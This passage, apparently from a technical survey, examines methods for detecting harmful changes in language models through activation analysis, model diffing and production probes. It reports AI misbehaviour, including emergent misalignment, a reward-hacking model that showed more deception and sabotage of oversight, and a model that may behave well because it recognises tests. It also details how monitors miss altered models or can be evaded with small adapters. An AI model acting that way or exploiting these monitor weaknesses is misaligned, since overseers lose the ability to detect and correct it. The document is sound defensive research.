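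Even the sign depended on the texts used for measurement. The first measurements used the same answers from which the researchers had built the direction. On 200 answers to other questions, LoRA also gave slightly negative values, between −0.03 and −0.08, while full fine-tuning gave −0.21. LoRA still scored higher, but a monitor that alerted only on positive movement would have missed the misaligned model.

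Nghiem and colleagues, by contrast, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning moved their smaller models in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91 in every dangerous test run. The training data may explain the difference. Nghiem and colleagues used openly harmful advice in their dangerous runs, and both methods produced misalignment. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code, only LoRA produced it. When Drake and Eberstadt switched to bad medical advice, 25% of the chat model's answers were misaligned after LoRA and 22% after full fine-tuning.

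A monitor should therefore compare an update with a harmless one made by the same method, instead of treating zero movement as normal.

### Scanning a model of unknown history

Someone who downloads a model may not have an earlier version to compare it with. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner that checks whether a model still separates harmful from harmless requests. For each of three safety concepts, it uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request to make something dangerous and a request to make a birdhouse. It builds a direction from each set of pairs and measures

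separation = (average harmful reading − average harmless reading) / standard deviation within the groups

If harmful requests average 5 along the direction, harmless ones average 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the separation is 4. The scanner classifies safety training as intact if the separation is above 3.5, weakened if it is from 2 to 3.5, and missing if it is lower. If a trusted copy of the original model is available, a second check compares the two models' directions.

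Messenger tested 14 models: seven ordinary chat models, two models without chat training and five with altered safety training. To estimate accuracy, Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models and classified the remaining one, repeating this for each model. The scanner put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the expected category. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%.

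Two of the scanner's four errors may reflect poor labels. It classified Mistral 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, as lacking safety training, and the model did comply with 95% of harmful requests. It gave the same classification, its lowest, to an altered Llama model that Messenger had labelled as weakened, and that model complied with 93%.

Across the 14 models, those with greater separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.546). With 14 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.83 to −0.02. The rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, was −0.42 and not statistically significant.

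The individual separation scores are uncertain too. The scanner measures separation on the same prompts it uses to choose the direction and layer, which tends to inflate the scores. One model scored 8.37, above its own 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Across all models and concepts, 62% of the intervals included the 3.5 threshold, so a different set of prompts could have changed many classifications.

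The scanner's two clear failures were altered models whose separation remained close to that of the originals:

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, altered | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered by fine-tuning | 5.45 | 97% |

The trait direction had rotated in the altered Gemma model. Messenger reports that comparing the model with a trusted copy detects this, but the result depends on the layer. A model fails the check if the cosine between the two directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. At one of the original Gemma model's best layers, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the altered model would have passed there. At some other layers, the cosine was as low as 0.70.

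Neither check detected the altered Llama model. Its direction was intact, and its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger examined, from 20% to 90% of the way through the network. The compliance figures are rough, because they come from 20 requests per model and a search for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer. The original model's 57% compliance rate is surprisingly high, and the search may have counted some evasive answers as compliance. Even so, the altered model complied with almost everything while its activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests.

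The scanner reads the activation at the end of the prompt, where a model can represent a request as harmful whether or not it then refuses. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning may have changed only the last layers or the choice of output tokens, but does not test this. It recommends following the scan with behavioural tests, even for a model that passes both checks.

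## Can activation differences reveal an unexpected change?

Trait directions can measure only the traits that somebody has named. The alternative, called model diffing, is to take the whole difference in activations between two versions of a model and work out afterwards what it represents.

### The raw difference

The simplest method runs the same text through both versions and subtracts the old activation from the new one at each token:

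δ = h_new − h_old

As with trait directions, this works only if both versions have the same architecture.

Averaging the activation differences over many texts removes the parts specific to individual texts and leaves the shift common to all of them. For example, if the differences on three passages are (1.2, 0.9), (0.8, −1.0) and (1.0, 0.1), the average is (1.0, 0.0). As with output divergences, averaging can also hide a large change that affects only a few texts.

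The length of δ indicates how much the model changed but not what changed. Patchscope translates δ into words by inserting it into the model's activations at the end of a prompt that only repeats words, then recording which tokens the model assigns high probability. Another method is to use δ as a steering vector and read what the model writes.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

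The researchers averaged δ over 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, using only the first five tokens of each passage. Although the passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, Patchscope returned words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. The cat model, when steered with its own δ, answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "a cozy cat coffee". At whichever token position gave the best result, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

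To score the method, the researchers gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. In some conditions, the agent could also send prompts to both versions. Another language model, which was given the actual purpose, graded each description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
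| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For the models trained on bad advice, the agent could earn it by naming either the subject or the fact that the advice was bad. The agent also knew that there was a purpose to find, so these figures don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm on harmless updates.

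The task was probably easier than auditing a commercial update. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can fit the data better by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the new version's activations along δ with the old version's values. All three models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning data less accurately, and two predicted ordinary web text more accurately.

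Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning examples substantially weakened the traces. With equal numbers of passages and examples, no agent averaged a grade above 2, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Commercial updates usually mix many kinds of data, so the 91% figure may not apply to them.

### Comparing features before and after

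A sparse autoencoder can split the change in activations into features that people can examine one at a time. The monitor passes both versions' activations through the same autoencoder, averages each feature over a set of texts, and ranks the features by how much their averages rose or fell. If a "praise" feature averages 0.05 before an update and 0.20 after, its change of 0.15 ranks it above a "legal language" feature that went from 0.30 to 0.31.

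Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method at OpenAI to study GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
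3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether misalignment appears, and subtract it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether misalignment fades.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

Ten features passed the steering tests. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Six of the other nine concerned sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews.

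The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, partly because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. The steering results are stronger evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour.

### Did the feature move before the behaviour?

To find out how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on 6,000 examples with different shares of insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. Misaligned answers appeared when 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, where the misalignment score was still 0%.

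The feature therefore changed at a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural score did. This does not show that the feature changes earlier during a single training run, because a separate model was trained for each share. A score of 0% on 44 prompts also does not rule out behaviour that is rare or that other prompts would elicit.

A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks gives a clearer example of a change that the behavioural score missed. It also scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

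In these experiments, Wang and colleagues already knew the misbehaviour and used prompts that elicited it. In a variant without those prompts, they ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise that they mattered. The researchers did not test how well the steering step would work without a known misbehaviour to measure. They add that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which made the relevant features more likely to stand out.

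*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) develops this approach with a comparison that cancels out features that shift merely because of the training subject. It takes the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject, then selects among them by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxicity, deception or mockery. This last step reintroduces expectations about the trait.

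### Crosscoders

An autoencoder trained on the old version may have no feature for something that an update has added. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features from both models at once. Each feature i has a single strength f_i on a given text but a separate direction d_i in each model:

h_old ≈ Σ f_i · d_i,old

h_new ≈ Σ f_i · d_i,new

If d_i,old has a length close to zero and d_i,new does not, the feature appears to exist only in the new model.

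*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that most of the features the standard crosscoder marked as unique to a chat model were not unique. The standard crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which discourages large feature strengths and long directions. In some cases, this penalty had shrunk a useful direction in the original model to zero. In others, the original model represented the same information through other features. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, produced mostly genuine differences.

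Standard crosscoders can also produce the opposite error by matching a new concept to an old one. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model and can compare models with different architectures. When the researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature appeared in all five runs of the method.

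A Llama feature for "American exceptionalism" reappeared in four of five runs. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the feature may contribute little to Llama's normal answers. A single comparison can produce thousands of candidate features, and only a few may matter. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but has not tested this.

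### A comparison during the training of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares features in the final version of a commercial model with those in an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of the prompts used for the comparison were invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence.

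The final model took no misaligned action in 100 of these scenarios. But the feature whose activation had risen most on them represented "fake or suspicious content", so the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test. The rise could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested, because Anthropic had measured the features on the prompts alone.

When the researchers suppressed features and directions related to recognising tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose to at most 8–9%, and for many of these features and directions it stayed at zero. Suppressing ten random features caused no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering. Recognition of tests therefore seems to explain some but not all of the improvement over Sonnet 4. The change was not wholly unexpected, because staff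 had seen the model mention more often that it was being tested.

The choice of texts determined what the comparison could find. Features changed little on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mainly in response to conversation formatting, such as the colon after "Human:". A monitor using only these two sets would have found no sign of the problem.

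Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and found no particularly concerning pattern. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests, as one would hope. A feature for spiritual content also became more active across a broad range of tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features chosen to represent concepts such as deception, but had difficulty tracing changes in behaviour to general internal mechanisms.

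Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes another method, in which a second network turned activations into short written explanations and a Claude-based investigator looked for thoughts the model had not expressed. The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the method was not designed to find changes that leave behaviour looking normal.

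### The CANARY score

In *CANARY*, Swapnil Parekh reduces the activation difference to a single score intended to respond to harmful training but not to changes in style. The auditor needs the original model, the fine-tuned one and 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts:

1. Subtract the original model's activation at the last token of each prompt from the fine-tuned model's, to get δ.
2. Pass δ through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model.
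3. Set the features classed as "style noise" to zero, and turn the remaining features back into a vector.
4. Square the length of this vector, and average over the prompts.

Suppose a harmful update moves a formatting feature by 3 and a reckless-advice feature by 1, while a harmless update moves only the formatting feature, by 3.1. If the features' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the unfiltered scores are 3² + 1² = 10 and 3.1² = 9.6, which are hard to tell apart. Without the formatting feature, the scores are 1 and 0.

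Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on medical advice of which 1% to 20% was harmful. The scores separated these models from cleanly fine-tuned ones with an AUROC of 1.000 at every share of harmful advice. At 1%, the 95% interval was 0.997 to 1.000. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level and a much cleaner result than the benign control gave in trait-space monitoring.

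### Limits of the result

The scores hardly depended on how much harmful data the model was trained on. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations when 1% of the data was harmful and 3.67 when 20% was. Even 1% may produce nearly the full effect, or the two groups may have differed in something besides the harmful examples. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful data. With the constants given for Qwen2.5-0.5B, it predicts an AUROC of about 0.62 at 1%, far below the reported 1.000.

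The abstract reports perfect detection at 1% harmful data across four architectures, but the detailed results are weaker. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, scored only about 0.82 at 5%, and Gemma 2B's perfect score was at 10%. No model had more than about 2 billion weights. The false positive rate of under 2.5% was inferred rather than measured, by assuming that clean scores follow a bell curve and setting the threshold two standard deviations above their average.

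When Parekh fine-tuned Qwen with a small LoRA adapter, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls using a small adapter to evade detection self-defeating, because it also limits how much harm an attacker can implant. This is doubtful, since Turner and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, produced emergent misalignment with even smaller adapters.

The claim to detect contamination before "any output-level method" rests on a narrow comparison. For whole models, the output baseline was the share of harmful answers to 30 prompts after logit difference amplification, which exaggerates what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning raises a token's score from 1.0 to 1.5, an amplification of 2 raises it to 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5. A detection required more than 5% of the answers to be harmful, which means at least two of the 30. The baseline first detected contamination when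 7.5% of the training data was harmful.

Comparing output distributions is much more sensitive than counting harmful answers. Log Probability Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though not whether the change was harmful. Parekh separately scored individual prompts to distinguish harmful requests from others. On this task, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs reached an AUROC of 0.96, the same as CANARY, while the length of the raw activation difference reached 0.88. A fair comparison for whole models would apply the KL divergence to the same contaminated and benign fine-tunes.

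### Does the filter remove style?

To choose which features to remove, Parekh amplifies the difference between the models and finds the features that this suppresses most. These tend to be active on most text, while the features that grow are almost inactive in the original model. Parekh interprets the suppressed features as formatting, punctuation and register (the formality of the language). This is plausible, because chat formatting dominated Anthropic's comparison on random questions. But a feature can be active on most text without being stylistic. For example, a feature for the general subject of medicine could be active throughout a medical dataset.

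The experiments do not isolate the filter's contribution. On single prompts, adding the autoencoder and the filter together raised the score from 0.88 to 0.96, so the autoencoder alone might account for the improvement. For whole models, changing the number of removed features left the AUROC at 1.000, which could mean that the filter is robust or unnecessary.

The autoencoder learned to represent activations, but CANARY applies it to differences between activations. Because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest features, encoding a difference is not the same as encoding two activations and subtracting the results. Parekh reports that the autoencoder reproduced 74% to 88% of the variance in the original models' activations, but this does not show how well it represents differences.

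When Parekh rewrote the harmful answers in benign-sounding clinical language, the AUROC stayed at 1.000. This shows that the score does not depend on harmful answers sounding harmful. It does not show whether a harmless change of style leaves the score low. The legal persona tests this only partly, because it changes the subject as well as the style.

A direct test would be to fine-tune one model on harmless medical answers and another on the same answers rewritten as blunt bulleted lists. If the filter works as intended, only the unfiltered score should differ between the two models. Researchers could also compare the filter with no filter, and with removing equally active features chosen at random. The LoRA models would suit this comparison, because an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 leaves room for a better filter to improve it.

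A filter that passed these tests could still remove useful evidence. Most of the features that Wang and colleagues linked to misalignment in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm or a similar tone, so a filter that removed every change of tone would have removed them.

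## How reliable are activation probes on live traffic?

A probe needs only the version in service, whereas comparing two models' activations requires both versions and a fixed set of prompts. A probe can score every conversation as it happens because the model has already computed the activations. Google and Anthropic use probes to screen for misuse. A monitor could also track the share of conversations that a probe flags and treat a rise as a sign of changed behaviour, but the probe's errors also affect that share.

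### From token scores to a conversation score

A linear probe computes a score z from an activation h:

z = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score z into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%. To train the probe, researchers run labelled conversations through the language model and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, but not the language model, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

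Each token has its own activation, so a conversation produces thousands of scores. Pooling combines them into one. The main methods are:

- **Mean:** average the scores of all tokens.
- **Maximum:** take the highest token score.
- **Rolling mean:** average the scores within each short window of tokens, and take the highest average.
- **Attention:** take a weighted average, in which a second set of trained weights determines how much each token counts.

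Suppose harmless tokens score −1, and a 1,000-token conversation contains a harmful request of ten tokens that each score 5. The mean is −0.94, so a probe that uses the mean misses the request, while the maximum and the highest ten-token average are both 5. If a harmless conversation contains one stray token that scores 5, the maximum is again 5, a false positive, but the highest ten-token average is only −0.4. Averaging over windows therefore helps avoid false positives from isolated spikes, although a longer conversation has more windows and so more chances of a false positive.

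### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the user's prompt. The researchers trained most of them on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, then tested them on other kinds of traffic. These included conversations that became malicious only over several turns, and prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts containing repositories averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

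| Method | Harmless flagged: short | Harmless flagged: long | Harmless flagged: multi-turn | Attacks missed: short | Attacks missed: long | Attacks missed: multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8% | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 14% | 75% | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3% | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11% | 9% | 3% | 26% |
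| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 20% | 9% | 6% | 14% |

The methods perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, taking the mean dilutes the harmful request so much that the probe misses nearly every attack, and ordinary attention pooling does little better. Taking the highest moving average catches the attacks but flags far more harmless text. The researchers chose the ten-token window, which handles long prompts well but still misses a quarter of multi-turn attacks. The harmless multi-turn conversations were about security and were designed to resemble attacks. The reported percentages imply that there were only 61 of these conversations, so the figures for them are rough.

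Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error that counted a flag on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

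A cascade combines the two methods. It accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap. Google has since deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, but the error rates above come from test sets.

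### Anthropic's probe and high-stakes conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reports figures from real traffic. The system's probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one stray token could not get a whole answer flagged. In deployment they use a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

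Anthropic ran the system on production traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the combined score marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Anthropic reports that the system requires about 1% extra computation.

The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe had flagged. The designers intended this, since a first-stage flag uses only a little computing time. But anyone who took the probe's 5.5% flag rate as the rate of dangerous requests would get a figure 110 times the refusal rate. The 0.05% refusal rate limits how many harmless requests the system could have refused, but it does not show how many harmful ones got through.

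In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect a broader category, conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations on synthetic data. On six other datasets, the probes had an average AUROC above 0.91.

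This AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic. The results are less impressive at a threshold strict enough for live use. When the researchers allowed 1% false positives, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model judge caught 55%. The researchers recommend probes as a first filter, and found that training on as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved the probes significantly.

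### From the flag rate to the behaviour rate

Let r be the true rate of a behaviour, t the share of real cases that the probe catches, and a its false positive rate, the share of other conversations that it flags. This is separate from the false alarm rate of a test for change. The overall flag rate f is

f = r · t + (1 − r) · a

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations and the probe catches 90% of cases. With a false positive rate of 1%, the flag rate is 0.09% + 0.999% = 1.09%. If an update raises the false positive rate to 2% without changing the model's behaviour, the flag rate becomes 0.09% + 1.998% = 2.09%. In 10,000 conversations from each version, the probe would flag about 109 before the update and 209 after it. Almost any statistical test would correctly detect the increase in the flag rate, but the increase comes entirely from false positives.

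Solving the formula for r gives the correction:

r = (f − a) / (t − a)

With the new false positive rate, this gives (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.1%, the true rate. With the old false positive rate, it gives 1.2%, twelve times the true rate.

The correction requires a very accurate value of a. Measuring the 2% rate on 10,000 harmless conversations gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.27 percentage points, nearly three times the rate of the behaviour. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 points would take about two million conversations. For a rare behaviour, counting the flagged conversations that a second, more accurate check confirms usually works better. In 100,000 conversations, the probe would flag 1,089 before the update and 2,088 after it, but both sets would contain the same 90 real cases. This count still depends on t, so if the update halved the share of real cases the probe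 catches, the number of confirmed cases would also halve.

The false positive rate also depends on the mix of prompts. The probe Google selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions grew from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic, the probe's false positive rate would rise from 0.76% to 1.3% even if the model stayed the same.

Longer conversations can also raise the risk of a false positive, because each repeated check adds another chance of one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false positive per task over ten independent checks.

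Gao also found that a threshold may not work as intended on new tasks, even if the model is unchanged. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which software agents encounter malicious instructions, thresholds meant to give 10% false positives gave 18.7% to 20.0%. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold meant to give 5% false positives, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Gao treats this result as inconclusive because there were fewer cases than the preset minimum of 40.

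### Why each version needs revalidation

The doubling in the example above is realistic. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to an updated model. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

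The rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base version of Mistral 7B and its chat version, which is a bigger change than most live updates make. But it also rose by a factor of 2.25 between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the default system prompt changed along with the weights. Between two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, the rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%.

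The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons, so checking it would have revealed none of this. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, raising every score by 0.27 standard deviations doubles a 1% false positive rate but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

A simple repair is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new version and use those scores to choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. It does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral chat model, the detection rate was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair. To measure the new detection rate, the monitor also has to rescore known harmful prompts. The stored prompts should resemble current traffic, for the reasons given above.

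Sometimes the probe's ranking of examples also gets worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two models after quantization and several kinds of fine-tuning. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, but in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning with LoRA or a variant that also quantizes the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and refusal training.

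Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and chose the best layer for each model. This may explain why Shire and Kim's AUROCs were more stable. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there but the old probes' weights no longer matched it. Duan could also repair the ranking without labels, by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. When Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, and the other did so in about half, so the threshold still has to be checked after realignment.

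### Has the probe learned the behaviour or the wording?

A probe can learn to use any feature that predicts the label in its training data. If most harmful examples mention chemicals and most harmless ones mention recipes, it can score well by detecting chemistry. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when they removed the word "emergency". They had tried to prevent this by removing training examples that a classifier could label correctly from word counts alone.

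The same kind of classifier can serve as a **text-only baseline**. If it matches the probe, as Garg's did for user attributes, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. Probes do sometimes beat this baseline. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes to predict when a safety classifier was wrong. Across six settings, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while a baseline using words and word fragments caught 7% to 56%. The difference was at least 21.6 percentage points in every setting.

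A **control task** tests how easily the probe can learn meaningless labels. For example, researchers can assign a random label to each opening word and give that label to every prompt that starts with the word. If the probe predicts these labels on new prompts almost as well as it predicts harmfulness, its success on the real task may show only that activations contain a lot of detail.

**Held-out domains** test whether the probe works on subjects absent from its training data. A random split of one dataset is a much easier test because both parts share topics and phrasing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for malicious prompts scored above 98% on familiar data, but had learned trigger words and instruction patterns and failed to generalise.

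Researchers can also train probes on data in which the behaviour does not always appear in its usual format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), standard probes for detecting whether a model was being tested classified more than 94% of ordinary requests as tests when those requests were formatted like a benchmark. Probes trained on paired data, in which tests and ordinary requests each appeared with and without the benchmark format, learned to distinguish tests from ordinary requests.

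### Do probes beat simple output measures?

A probe that passes these controls may still add little to signals that are easier to obtain. Gao points out that an activation is a fixed function of the model's input, so with unlimited data and computing power, a classifier that saw the whole input could do at least as well as the probe. Any practical advantage of the probe comes from the processing the model has already done.

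Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared probes with simple measures of uncertainty for detecting incorrect tool calls, the commands that an agent sends to other software. One measure, the entropy of the model's token probabilities, had a higher AUROC than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and test condition. Only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In that case, entropy scored 0.758 and the probe scored 0.431, which is worse than chance. The comparison somewhat favours entropy, because the probe read a single activation before the tool call began, while entropy used the tokens of the call itself.

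Two other studies found smaller differences, in the probes' favour. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when models would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of an entropy-based predictor, but the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. The probe beat a word-based classifier by 0.11, and would have looked clearly successful if that had been the only comparison.

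Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem was correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking. No single probe was better at finding the step where the reasoning failed than a rule based only on the length of the text.

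A probe can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the other measures. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A team that already records log probabilities should therefore test how much adding a probe improves detection.

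### Readable information may not affect behaviour

A probe can use any pattern in the activations that predicts its labels, even if the later layers don't use it. For instance, a model might represent that a request is in French without this affecting whether it refuses. The fine-tuned Llama model that Messenger examined still separated harmful from harmless requests internally while complying with almost all of them.

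Steering along the probe's direction can test whether a model uses the information the probe detects. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can influence behaviour, though the model may not normally rely on it. If nothing changes, the model may not use that information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

A probe's usefulness for detecting behavioural shifts depends on whether its labels describe the prompt or the response. The Gemini probes classify only what users ask. If an update made Gemini comply with more cyberattack requests, the probes' flag rate could stay the same because the requests would be the same. Duan's most stable probe, whose AUROC fell substantially in only 8% of cases, is called "refusal-compliance", but its labels recorded whether each prompt was safe, so it could remain accurate on a model that had stopped refusing altogether.

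## What does it mean when outputs and internal readings disagree?

Two versions of a model can write almost the same text while their activations differ. The reverse can also happen, as with the altered Llama model that passed both of Messenger's checks while complying with nearly every harmful request. Theory explains why the first disagreement is possible, and a study by Jerry Kaplan produced it in a model with a known training history.

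### Similar outputs from different activations

At its last layer, a language model scores each token by multiplying the entries of the activation by the matching entries of the token's vector and adding the results. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that two such models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions while no linear map (any combination of rotating, stretching and flattening the space) comes close to turning one model's activations into the other's.

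The proof works by rearranging tokens. Suppose there are four tokens and each activation has two entries, so we can describe each vector's direction as a point on a compass. In the first model, the vectors for tokens A, B, C and D point north, east, south and west, and the activation points in the same direction as the vector for the right answer. The second model swaps the vectors for B and C, so that B points south and C points east, and swaps the activations for those answers too.

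Suppose every token vector has length L and every activation has length 1. On a prompt whose answer is A, both models give A a score of L. The first model gives C a score of −L and B and D a score of 0, while the second gives B a score of −L and C and D a score of 0. If L is 5, both models choose A 98.7% of the time, and the KL divergence between them is 0.048 bits. If L is 10, they choose A 99.99% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.0007 bits.

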